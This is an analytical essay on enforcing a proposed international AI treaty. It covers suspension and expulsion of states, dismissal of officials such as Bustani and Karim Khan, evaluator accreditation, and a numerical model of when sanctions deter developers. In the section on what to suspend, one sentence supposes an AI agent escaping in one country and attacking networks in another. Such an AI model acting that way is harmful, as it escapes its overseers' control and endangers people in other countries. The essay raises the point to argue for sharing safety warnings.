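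How a government responds to enforcement on AI depends largely on what it believes it is giving up. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing superintelligence, because nobody could control it. A government that agreed would see enforcement as protection, and might welcome inspectors who could prove that its rivals had stopped. A government that expected superintelligence to bring wealth and military dominance would see the same measures as an attempt to keep it weak, and might hide or speed up its work. The draft treaty obliges members not to regard protective actions as provocative, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to honour that clause.

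Most governments do not appear to share Miotti's view yet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was more willing to approve talks because he was confident in America's lead, but approving talks is a much smaller step than accepting limits.

Force can also make it harder to confirm that the dangerous work has stopped. Under the draft treaty, protective actions can end once inspectors certify this, which requires access. After the strikes on Iran, nuclear inspectors lost access and could no longer account for the uranium. Copies of a model are far easier to hide than uranium, and a strike on a data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact. Drafters should therefore require governments to admit inspectors throughout any dispute, and offer early sanctions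 relief to those that keep their laboratories open to inspection.

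## Suspending member states and removing officials

Inspectors are most likely to keep their access during a dispute if the accused state remains a member with duties, so an international body has to be careful about how it punishes its members. *Suspension* takes away some or all of a state's rights for a time, and *expulsion* ends its membership. The equivalent for the body's officials and experts is *removal*, which means dismissal before their term ends.

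### From a lost vote to lost membership

Existing treaties provide for a range of penalties, from the loss of a vote to the loss of membership.

| Penalty | Rule | Ground | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vote | UN Charter, Article 19; IAEA Statute, Article XIX.A | Owing two years' contributions | Nobody, unless members vote to excuse the debt |
| Loss of chosen rights, such as holding office | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Missing a deadline to correct a breach | The Conference, usually on the Executive Council's recommendation |
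| Suspension of membership rights | UN Charter, Article 5 | The Security Council has already taken preventive or enforcement action against the state | The General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation |
| Suspension of membership rights | IAEA Statute, Article XIX.B | Persistent violation of the Statute or a related agreement | The General Conference, on the board's recommendation |
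| Expulsion | UN Charter, Article 6 | Persistent violation of the Charter's principles | The General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation |

The UN has never suspended or expelled a member under Articles 5 and 6 of its Charter. Both steps require the Security Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. In 1974 the United States, the United Kingdom and France vetoed a proposal to expel South Africa over apartheid. The General Assembly instead kept South Africa's delegates out of its debates for two decades by rejecting their credentials, although the country remained a member.

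The Assembly improvised again in 1992, when it barred Serbia and Montenegro from its work and told them to apply for membership rather than inherit Yugoslavia's seat. Some delegations said this amounted to expulsion, according to the United Nations' record of practice under the two articles, but the UN's chief lawyer held that the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. Ghana's delegate warned that strict adherence to the Charter's membership rules was the only sure protection for small states. If the United States and China could veto every suspension from an AI body, its members would probably look for similar ways around the formal procedure, and an accused state would lose any hearing the treaty had promised it.

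The IAEA has no power to expel a member. In 1988, while members were arguing over South Africa, developing countries asked the Agency's lawyers what suspension would involve. The resulting *Legal Opinion on the Suspension of a Member State* (1988) concluded that a suspended state would lose its seat and vote in the General Conference, its eligibility for the board, technical and financial assistance, and the reports that members routinely receive. It would probably also lose research contracts and the chance to host meetings.

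The suspended state would still have to pay its contributions. Its safeguards agreements, which give inspectors their access, would stay in force because they do not depend on membership. North Korea's agreement stayed in force for the same reason after the country left the Agency in 1994. The lawyers also noted that an expelled state would have to reapply for membership, whereas a suspension could end once its cause had gone. But the Statute has no procedure for ending a suspension, so the lawyers had to assume that the board and the General Conference would both need to agree.

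### Syria keeps its duties

The OPCW suspended only some of Syria's rights. In July 2020, after investigators had attributed the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any chemical weapons it still held, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Agence Europe reported 87 votes in favour and 15 against. Quinn and Masterson (2021) noted in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

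The Conference's decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), was "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations, so Syria still had to declare its weapons, admit inspectors and cooperate with investigators. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (2026) that Syria could also attend meetings and submit documents.

The penalty did not change the government's behaviour. Reuters (2026) called it "largely symbolic". In August 2023 a UN official told the Security Council that Syria had still not fully accounted for its programme, and OPCW members later voted to restrict Syria's access to materials for making poison gas, according to The Independent's *Members of global chemical weapons watchdog vote*. Syria began cooperating only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

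Partial suspension proved more useful after that. The new government inherited Syria's duties along with its membership, and inspectors could return without negotiating a new treaty. From March 2025 they took samples, interviewed former weapons experts and collected documents they had been unable to see for more than a decade. In April 2026 Syria still had no vote, but it filed its required monthly report on the destruction of its weapons (OPCW, 2026).

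The members had made the suspension too hard to lift, however. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights once it had completed every listed measure. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still open on 29 June 2026. Members did not want to keep punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's missing records. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council use progress so far to decide whether to restore Syria's rights, and declared that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026.

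An AI treaty could avoid the need for such an exception by returning rights in stages. A state might become eligible for office again once inspectors had full access, and regain its vote once it had filed a complete declaration. Old questions that the state could not answer alone would stay open, but they would not delay the return of either right.

### Russia and the Council of Europe

Suspending Russia from the Human Rights Council in 2022 could take away little except its elected seat, and Russia announced on the day of the vote that it was leaving the Council. Russia still had to undergo the Council's periodic review of its human rights record, as every UN member does. The Council also appointed an expert to monitor human rights in Russia, but Russia refused to cooperate with her.

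The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had more to lose by excluding Russia, because its members accept the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints from individuals against their own governments. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the organisation's Parliamentary Assembly suspended the Russian delegates' voting rights. The delegates stopped attending, and from 2017 their government withheld its budget contributions. The Assembly readmitted them in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. The retreat was humiliating, but people in Russia had been able to take their government to the Court throughout.

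On 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the member states of the Council of Europe suspended Russia's right to be represented there but left it under the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. On 15 March Russia gave notice that it would withdraw, and the next day the other members expelled it with immediate effect. The Court can still rule on what Russia did up to 16 September 2022, but not on anything later. Thousands of cases were pending on that date, and Russia had already passed a law against carrying out new judgments.

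Expelling Russia as a punishment also ended its obligation to answer to the Court. Supporters could reply that Russia already ignored many judgments, that a government waging such a war had no place in a human rights organisation, and that Russia was leaving anyway. The last point is persuasive, because expulsion probably ended the Court's jurisdiction at most a few months earlier than withdrawal would have. But that point would not justify expelling a state that was willing to stay.

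### What an AI body should suspend

An AI body could take away a state's vote, its offices, its right to nominate experts, and its access to confidential evaluations of other countries' developers. Poorer members would probably miss technical help the most. The United States and China might care more about losing access to each other's evaluations, if they had agreed to share any.

A suspended state should still have to admit inspectors, report incidents and pay its contributions. It should also keep its right to be heard in its own case and keep receiving urgent safety warnings. An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack networks in another, so cutting a government off from warnings would also endanger people outside its borders. A separate agreement on inspections, like the IAEA's safeguards agreements, would keep those duties in force whatever happened to the state's membership.

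With those rules in place, expulsion seems to add little. Even if a member used its seat to steal developers' secrets, the body could stop it by suspending its access to them. Leaving expulsion out of the treaty, as the IAEA's founders did, also prevents a government from deliberately getting itself expelled and then claiming that it has no duties left.

### How an appeal halved a sanction

Members who are angry with a government may suspend it for longer than its conduct justifies. When the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport, sanctioned Russia, judges who had no part in the decision reviewed the sanction.

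In 2018 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) lifted its suspension of Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that Russia hand over data from its Moscow laboratory. The data arrived in January 2019, and investigators found that someone had deleted and altered records. In December 2019 WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant and proposed four years of penalties, including a ban on Russia's flag and anthem at the Olympics and other major championships. RUSADA disputed the decision, so the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland. Under WADA's rules the penalties could not start until the Court had ruled.

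On 17 December 2020 the arbitrators upheld the finding against RUSADA but cut the sanction to two years. They considered whether the consequences were proportionate, and said they wanted to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. They also relaxed some of the terms, letting athletes wear their national colours and have "Russia" on their uniforms if the words "neutral athlete" were equally prominent. The shorter ban still covered the Tokyo and Beijing Games but ended before the 2024 Paris Olympics.

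WADA's supporters thought the reduction rewarded a state that had tampered with evidence, but much of the penalty's burden fell on athletes who had never touched the laboratory's files. The appeal also made the finding harder to dismiss as political, because the same judges who reduced the penalty had confirmed the breach. A tribunal for an AI body should have the same power to confirm a breach and shorten a suspension, but it should not take a year to rule. Suspending a member's vote does little irreversible harm, so the suspension could begin at once and lapse if the tribunal had not ruled within, say, 90 days.

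### The dismissal of José Bustani

Officials need protection from the governments they may have to criticise, but members also need a way to dismiss an official who is corrupt or incapable. The OPCW had no written rule for dismissal when the United States sought to remove its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani.

Bustani took office in 1997, and in 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term, until May 2005. Early in 2002 the American government, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, demanded that he leave. It accused him of financial mismanagement, demoralising his staff and taking ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said the reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have gone there while the American government was arguing that only force could deal with Iraq's alleged weapons. John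 Bolton, who led the American campaign against Bustani, maintained that the problem was his management.

Bustani refused to resign. In March the United States proposed a no-confidence motion against him in the Executive Council, but only 17 of the 41 members supported it, short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, where abstentions would not count. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states that took part voted to remove him.

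He took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its members. In July 2003 the judges rejected that argument and found the dismissal unlawful. They said the accusations were too vague, and that officials would be open to political pressure if members could end their appointments at will. The judges did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but said the official must first be able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

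The Tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 for moral injury. He did not return to office, because his successor had taken over a year earlier. The OPCW had to pay, so all its members shared the cost, including those that had opposed the dismissal. Such a judgment does little to deter a powerful state, which gets the vacancy it wanted and pays only its share of the damages. An official of an AI body should therefore be able to obtain a ruling before a dismissal becomes final. In the meantime, the official could be on paid leave, with a deputy in charge.

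### Removing the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. Its treaty, the Rome Statute, sets the grounds and majorities for removing court officials, and makes judges harder to remove than the prosecutor. At the older International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, governments have no say in removing judges.

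| Official | Grounds for removal | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW director-general, in 2002 | None in the treaty | Two-thirds of votes cast by member states |
| ICC prosecutor | Serious misconduct, serious breach of duty, or inability to do the job | More than half of all member states, by secret ballot |
| ICC judge | The same | Two-thirds of the other judges, then two-thirds of all member states, by secret ballot |
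| ICJ judge | No longer meeting the conditions for office | All the other judges |

In 2024 a lawyer on the staff of the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. AFP's *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan removed over 'serious misconduct'* (2026) quotes her later remark to CNN that he was "everyone's boss". That authority over staff is a good reason to use outside investigators, and the ICC asked the UN's internal oversight office to look into the case. Khan took leave in May 2025, and his deputies ran the office.

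The UN investigators found evidence of sexual contact without consent. A panel of three judges reviewed their work and agreed that such evidence existed, but concluded that it did not prove serious misconduct beyond reasonable doubt, according to Brussels Signal (2026). The member states' executive committee then sided with the investigators and suspended Khan in June 2026. On 24 July the Assembly of States Parties, in which every member state has a vote, removed him. AP's *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (2026) reported that he was the first ICC prosecutor to lose office in this way.

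The vote was 82 to 13, with 15 abstentions, according to AFP's sources. That was 19 more votes than the required majority of the ICC's 125 members, but two fewer than the number needed to remove a judge. Earlier that day, Sierra Leone had proposed making removal harder, but the motion failed, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). Members should not be able to change the threshold in either direction once they know whose job is at stake.

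Khan's lawyer said that Khan had been unable to make submissions and that the Assembly had shut him out of the session, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). He promised a legal challenge, which Prospect's *Donald Trump versus the ICC* (2026) described as unlikely to succeed. His complaint about the judges' panel deserves a serious answer. Either the criminal standard of proof applied, in which case the states overruled the only judges who had applied it, or a lower standard was enough, in which case someone should have settled that before the panel began.

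The politics made the outcome even harder to accept. In 2024 Khan obtained arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan and, by the end of 2025, on eight other ICC officials (UN News, 2026). Some of Khan's supporters saw his removal as an attack on the warrants, but ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* quotes the Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands denying that it was a "political proxy vote". The warrants stayed in force because only the ICC's judges can withdraw them. An AI body could protect its cases in the same way, by keeping a dismissed investigator's findings in place unless a tribunal decided that the misconduct had affected them.

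Nominations to replace Khan opened on 31 October 2026 and close on 31 January 2027, and the election is due in December 2027, according to Europa Press' *La Asamblea de Estados Parte inicia el proceso* (2026). That schedule would leave the office without an elected head for about 17 months. In February 2027 the ICC will open a confidential channel for complaints about the candidates. An AI body could take the same precaution before its first appointments.

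### Conflicts of interest among AI experts

An AI body could avoid some dismissals by not appointing people with disqualifying interests. The nearest existing model is the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. AP (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general chose its members from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies, and that they serve three-year terms. The General Assembly resolution that founded the panel requires members to serve in a personal capacity and to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. It also allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and it bars UN employees.

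These rules did not prevent disputes over the appointments. Ukraine abstained because the Panel included a Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, and the American delegate complained that the selection was not transparent. Disclosure alone may be enough for a panel that summarises research, but if a panel's opinion could lead to a developer losing its licence, the rules would also have to specify which interests disqualify a person and what happens to someone who conceals one.

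The body should not treat strong opinions as conflicts of interest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, distinguishes between holding a view and standing to gain from it. An AI researcher who has publicly argued for a pause in development may be hard to work with, but does not profit if a developer loses a case. Someone who owns shares in the developer or is negotiating for a job there has a personal stake in the outcome.

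| Person | Interests to disclose | When the person must stand aside or leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist advising on standards | Employment, shares, grants and free computing from developers | Stands aside when drafting a rule that would mainly benefit a funder |
| Expert judging a case | The same, for the past three years, plus close relatives' interests | Cannot sit if any interest involves the accused or a direct competitor |
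| Investigator or other official | All income, shares and job offers | Sells any shares in developers before starting, and reports job offers within days |
| Company representative | The employer's interest in each item on the agenda | May give evidence in a case but leaves before the discussion of it |

The three-year period is a judgement about how long loyalties last. A much longer period would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Officials would also need a waiting period before joining a developer, perhaps a year on partial pay. Otherwise, a company could remove a troublesome inspector by offering them a large salary.

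The body's funding can also create a conflict of interest. SCSP proposes that governments pay most of the costs of its forum, because suspicion that companies had bought influence would undermine the forum. Companies would pay a smaller share, in proportion to their market value. The levy on developers would carry less risk than donations, as long as no developer could delay payment while the body was investigating it.

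### Terms that are hard to interfere with

A government or company can also control experts by replacing them when their terms end. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the US Federal Reserve as a model for preventing this. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and have legal protection against dismissal without cause, and the Fed does not depend on Congress for its annual budget. By contrast, the members of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group at the time were appointed by the company's leadership, rotated every year and had no protection from removal.

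The terms of all 40 members of the UN's scientific panel end in early 2029, so whoever controls the next selection could replace every member at once. An AI body with 15 expert judges could stagger its appointments, choosing three judges a year for five-year terms. A government that gained control of appointments would then need three years to choose a majority. Making the terms non-renewable would also remove the judges' temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.

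Secure terms of office do not help if the institution cannot carry out its own decisions. Caputo recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company's staff and investors could put enough pressure on it to reverse the decision. An international body that depended on one country for money, computing power or technical staff would be in a similar position if it tried to dismiss that country's preferred official.

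### Withdrawing an evaluator's accreditation

The body would discipline outside evaluators by withdrawing their accreditation, since it does not employ them. Jefferson Public Radio reported that California had sped up laws to create a register of AI auditors and set standards for them before its expert panel proposed letting the state revoke their licences. In sport, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation in 2015, after investigators accused it of covering up positive tests, and revoked it in 2016.

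Revocation can do too much damage when there are few evaluators. In 2002 an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for the failed energy company Enron, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm, and its former clients had four large auditors to choose from instead of five. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, so losing one by mistake would weaken oversight of every developer.

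The penalty should therefore depend on the fault. An evaluator that used a poor test could lose its accreditation for that kind of test until it passed a check. One that falsified a result, sold confidential information or hid a payment from a developer should lose all its accreditations. The body would then have to repeat at least the evaluations on which current licences depended, starting with those of the developers that had paid the evaluator the most.

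A developer facing an unwelcome result has a motive to accuse the evaluator, so a complaint should not stop the evaluation unless an independent officer finds serious evidence for it. If the evaluator has to stand aside, the body should appoint the replacement and give it the existing data, so that the developer doesn't gain time or influence over the choice.

### Grounds for dismissal

The treaty could limit the dismissal of an official or expert to a short list of grounds:

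- taking money or instructions from a government or developer;
- deliberately disclosing confidential information, except through a protected whistleblower channel;
- concealing a conflict of interest;
- falsifying evidence or a finding;
- serious abuse of staff or others;
- inability to do the job for a set period, such as six months.

The grounds for removal should not include "loss of confidence" or poor management in general, since the campaign against Bustani relied on accusations of that kind. A head of the body who manages badly but honestly might then stay until the end of the term. Terms of four or five years keep that harm tolerable, and members could meanwhile give a deputy control of the budget.

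A panel of judges from outside the body should hold a hearing and decide whether the official committed the misconduct. It could use the "comfortable satisfaction" standard of proof that doping tribunals use. If the panel found misconduct, member states would vote on whether to dismiss the official. They could not dismiss an official whom the panel had cleared. This rule would have kept Khan in office if the ICC's panel had reached the same conclusion under a lower standard than the criminal one, and many people would have found that unjust to his accuser. But without the rule, any official's job would depend on having enough friendly governments.

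Dismissal should need the support of more than half of all members, so that 48 votes could not remove an official when 50 other states had opposed the motion or abstained. A secret ballot makes sense for dismissals because the greater danger is that a powerful state will punish those that refuse to help it. Votes on sanctions should be public, since governments have to carry out sanctions and should answer for them. A state that is withholding its contributions should have no vote on a dismissal, even if it owes less than two years' worth.

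A government can also penalise officials without any vote. The United States has used sanctions to freeze the assets of ICC officials and bar those officials from entering the country. It never joined the ICC, so it broke no duty under the Rome Statute. But an AI treaty could forbid members to penalise anyone for work done for the body. It could also require the host country to keep bank accounts and visas available to officials under foreign sanctions.

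## What makes a threatened sanction credible

A sanction can prevent a breach only if the party tempted to commit it expects to suffer for it. A *credible threat* is one that those who must impose the sanction would have reason to carry out. Even a severe penalty written into a treaty will deter nobody if every developer knows that governments would harm themselves too much by imposing it.

### A developer's calculation

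Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a breach, *q* the chance that a sanction then takes effect, *S* the cost of that sanction to the developer, and *G* the developer's gain from the breach. A developer that thinks only about money will keep to the rule if

*p* × *q* × *S* > *G*

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion could gain $2 billion by skipping a required safety test. That is about 18 days of sales, so beating a rival to market by a few weeks might be worth that much. The table compares a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the EU's maximum for a large developer, with a 90-day exclusion from markets that provide 40 per cent of sales. The exclusion would cost the developer $40 billion × 0.4 × 90/365, or $3.9 billion.

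| Sanction | Cost if imposed | Expected cost when *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4 | Expected cost when *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent fine | $1.2 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.86 billion |
| 90-day exclusion | $3.9 billion | $0.79 billion | $2.8 billion |

Only the exclusion would deter this developer, and only at the higher odds. The $1.2 billion fine would not deter it even if it were certain, because the developer would gain $2 billion by breaking the rules. To deter it, the fine would have to be about 7 per cent of turnover at the higher odds and 25 per cent at the lower odds.

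If governments will not accept fines of that size, they can set a smaller fine and also make the developer give up what it gained. The condition then becomes *p* × *q* × (*S* + *G*) > *G*. At the higher odds, the 3 per cent fine and the forfeited gain together have an expected cost of $2.3 billion, which is enough to deter the breach. Nobody can measure the value of a head start exactly, but the body could order the developer to keep the model off the market for the amount of time the breach had saved.

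The example treats all lost revenue as lost profit, but a developer that serves fewer customers also spends less on computing. If it loses only 70 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, the expected cost of the exclusion falls to just under $2 billion and the breach becomes profitable again. The expected cost would rise again if customers switched to a rival and never returned.

The chance that a sanction takes effect, *q*, usually depends on several people. If members must vote for it, a court must decline to suspend it and regulators must apply it, and each of these is 90 per cent likely, *q* is only 0.73. Each step added to protect the accused weakens the threat a little, so drafters have a reason to leave out steps that don't protect anyone.

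### What delay does to a threat

A company gives less weight to a cost it will bear in several years than to one it will bear next month. If the developer discounts the future by 20 per cent a year, a two-year wait reduces the expected cost of the exclusion from $2.84 billion to $1.97 billion, slightly less than the gain.

Sales growth can offset the effect of delay on an exclusion, because an exclusion applies to whatever the developer is selling when it begins. If the developer discounts future losses at 20 per cent a year and its sales grow at the same rate, delay does not weaken the threat. A fine fixed in dollars does not grow with sales, so delay still weakens it.

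But delay also reduces *q*. Governments change, witnesses move to other jobs, and officials lose interest in a model that the developer has already replaced. A company that expects to dominate its market or go bankrupt within two years has little reason to fear a penalty in the third year. By then, the executives who chose to break the rules may have sold their shares and left. National law could require developers to hold back part of senior managers' pay for several years and cancel it if investigators establish a breach.

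### Penalties that keep developers away

Drafters cannot solve the problem simply by making *S* enormous. A developer that can choose whether to sign the body's terms will also consider the chance, *e*, that the body punishes it by mistake. Suppose that joining and following the rules brings it a net benefit of *B*, perhaps because members buy only from participants. Two conditions must then hold:

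- (*p* × *q* − *e*) × *S* > *G*, so that a participant does better by following the rules than by cheating;
- *B* > *e* × *S*, so that an honest developer does better by joining than by staying out.

The first condition sets a minimum for the penalty and the second sets a maximum. Assume that *B* is $0.2 billion, the gain from cheating is still $2 billion, and the body punishes 2 per cent of honest developers by mistake. At the higher odds, any penalty between $2.9 billion and $10 billion satisfies both conditions. At the lower odds, no penalty satisfies both, because it would take more than $11.1 billion to stop cheating, and anything above $10 billion would keep an honest developer away.

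A larger penalty therefore discourages both cheating and joining, whereas better detection discourages only cheating. But detection has to be accurate as well as frequent. If the body wrongly punished 6 per cent of honest developers instead of 2 per cent, the workable range at the higher odds would shrink to between $3.0 billion and $3.3 billion, and the 90-day exclusion would be too severe. Spending money on investigators and a fair hearing makes a given sanction more effective and more acceptable.

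Members can also raise *B*. If more governments reserve their public contracts for participants, a developer loses more by staying out and will accept a larger risk of an unjust penalty. A developer can't choose to stay out if its home state makes the rules compulsory, but its government faces a similar choice when it decides whether to join the treaty.

### What punishing costs

The calculation so far takes *q* as given, but *q* depends on governments that have costs of their own. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) describes a "sanctioners' dilemma", in which all the members of a group would gain if someone punished a violator, but each would rather leave the expense to the others.

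Suppose a breach costs each of 20 governments $100 million. Any one of them could end the breach by closing its market to the developer, but that government would lose $300 million through more expensive software and retaliation by the developer's home state. None would act alone, even though ending the breach would save the governments $2 billion in total. If they shared the cost of the sanction equally, each would pay $15 million to avoid a $100 million loss.

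In Thompson's model, a state decides whether to break a rule, a powerful state decides whether to punish it, and other countries decide whether to support the punishment. The powerful state compares the harm it suffers from the violation, *v*, with the material cost of the sanction, *m*. If other countries think it is bullying the target, it also suffers political damage, *r*. It punishes the violation if *v* > *m* when other countries support it, but only if *v* > *m* + *r* when they object. The first state can predict this, and breaks the rule if it expects no punishment or one it can bear.

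Thompson argues that international institutions make punishment more likely by lowering these costs. An AI body could lower *r* with a finding from independent investigators, which would give undecided governments less reason to suspect that the sanction was a disguised trade war. It could lower *m* by having members act on the same day, which would spread any retaliation among them.

Market exclusion hurts a developer less when some governments decline to take part, because the developer can keep selling in their countries. If the excluding countries provided 20 per cent of the imaginary developer's sales instead of 40 per cent, the expected cost at the higher odds would fall from $2.8 billion to $1.4 billion, and the breach would be profitable. One of Thompson's assumptions therefore does not suit market exclusion. He assumes that opposition from other countries adds to the punisher's burden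 without reducing the harm to the target, and he cites research that found no simple link between the number of countries taking part and the success of sanctions.

A very powerful state may be willing to enforce rules alone because it gains so much from them, or because it fears that one unpunished breach will cause rules it values to collapse. In AI, the obvious candidates are the United States and China. Each would have much more reason to punish the other's developers than its own, and other governments would doubt the motives of both.

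### Why a home state may shield its developer

A developer's home state receives most of the taxes and jobs the developer provides, and perhaps military advantages, while the damage from a breach can occur anywhere. Suppose a breach threatens $4 billion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it at home, and stopping it would cost the home economy $1.5 billion. Stopping it is worthwhile for the world as a whole, but a government that counts only its own country's losses would refuse, because it would be paying $1.5 billion to avoid $1 billion of harm.

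The developer will also fight back. A post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) discusses Stephen Chaudoin's working paper on what happens after an international institution announces that a government is breaking the rules. The announcement may mobilise people who would benefit from compliance, but those who profit from the breach can work harder to defend it. A finding against a large developer could similarly lead to more lobbying of its home government and no change in policy.

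Governments do not always protect domestic companies. California sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face, which is also based in the United States, and the federal government forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. Both governments were responding to a danger at home, and they might have been slower to act if all the victims had been abroad.

If a country could lose its certification because its government protects one offender, every law-abiding developer there has a reason to lobby the government to enforce the rules. This is another reason to keep the loss of certification in reserve.

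### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the following period, plus a 30 per cent penalty. A country that was 100 million tonnes over would have had to give up 130 million tonnes of its next allowance. It would also have lost the right to sell allowances to other countries.

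But governments had not yet agreed on the limits for the next period, so an offender could demand a generous new limit to cancel out the penalty, or refuse to accept any limit at all. The Protocol also required an amendment before such penalties could be legally binding, and the parties never adopted one.

Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to reduce its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it would leave the Protocol, and Canada's withdrawal took effect a year later, before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its target. The environment minister said the alternative was to spend about 14 billion Canadian dollars on allowances from abroad. The United States had never ratified the Protocol, so it faced no penalty.

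Countries reported their emissions fairly accurately under Kyoto, so *p* was high, but *q* was close to zero for any country willing to leave. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) concludes that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. It considers trade restrictions as a way to do this, but warns that powerful ones may lack credibility and legitimacy.

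### Aid and trade restrictions under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it set hard limits on production and consumption that became stricter over time, and many people credit it with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. It also bars members from trading in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

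The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members was credible because members were giving up CFCs anyway, so they lost almost nothing by enforcing it. Each time another government joined, the countries still outside lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional costs of changing their factories. Every UN member state has since joined.

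Members combined help with pressure when a country fell short. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs on time. Other governments helped pay to close its factories, but they made the money depend on progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russian production ended in 2000.

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), Barrett attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to credible sanctions combined with well-designed arrangements for compliance. But in 1994 he wrote that the Protocol might not have improved much on what countries would have done without it. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler similarly concluded that its reductions were ones that polluters were already prepared to make voluntarily. The treaty's history makes Barrett's two judgements easier to reconcile. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs, and later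 amendments required them to stop. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes. The trade ban probably did more to bring in other countries than to make the first members comply.

An AI treaty could copy the combination. Scholefield and colleagues list shared AI resources and a joint research laboratory among the benefits that might attract members. The trade ban would be harder to copy, because the Montreal Protocol's members were giving up CFCs, whereas members of an AI treaty would want to keep using AI. A threat to exclude one developer is believable if customers can switch to a rival that follows the rules, but a threat to refuse all American or Chinese AI is much less believable.

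### Treaties that enforce themselves

No world government enforces treaties, so their members have to find it worthwhile to stay and comply. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models to examine when this is possible. In one, countries decide whether to join, and the treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the other, countries interact repeatedly and can punish a violator later.

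The second model also requires that the punishers would rather carry out a punishment than cancel it, a demanding condition that economists call renegotiation-proofness. If a punishment also hurts those who impose it, they will be tempted to forgive the violator and start afresh, and a violator who foresees this will not be deterred. Members can easily meet this condition when they ban a product they no longer want, but not when they ban software their hospitals depend on.

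In both models, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource. AI may be a more favourable case because few states are home to frontier developers, so an agreement between two or three of them would cover most of the dangerous work. But a small group is also fragile. If 1 of 150 members leaves a climate treaty, the others may carry on, whereas few would expect the United States to keep to limits on AI after China had left.

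### Are most breaches deliberate?

Credible punishment matters less if governments seldom mean to break the rules. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments usually try to keep their promises and that many breaches are not calculated to gain an advantage. Officials spend years negotiating a treaty that suits their country, and their departments then follow its rules out of habit.

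When governments fall short, Chayes and Chayes first consider whether the cause is unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They would respond by settling disputes about meaning, helping the government concerned and making everyone's conduct more visible. They consider military and economic sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

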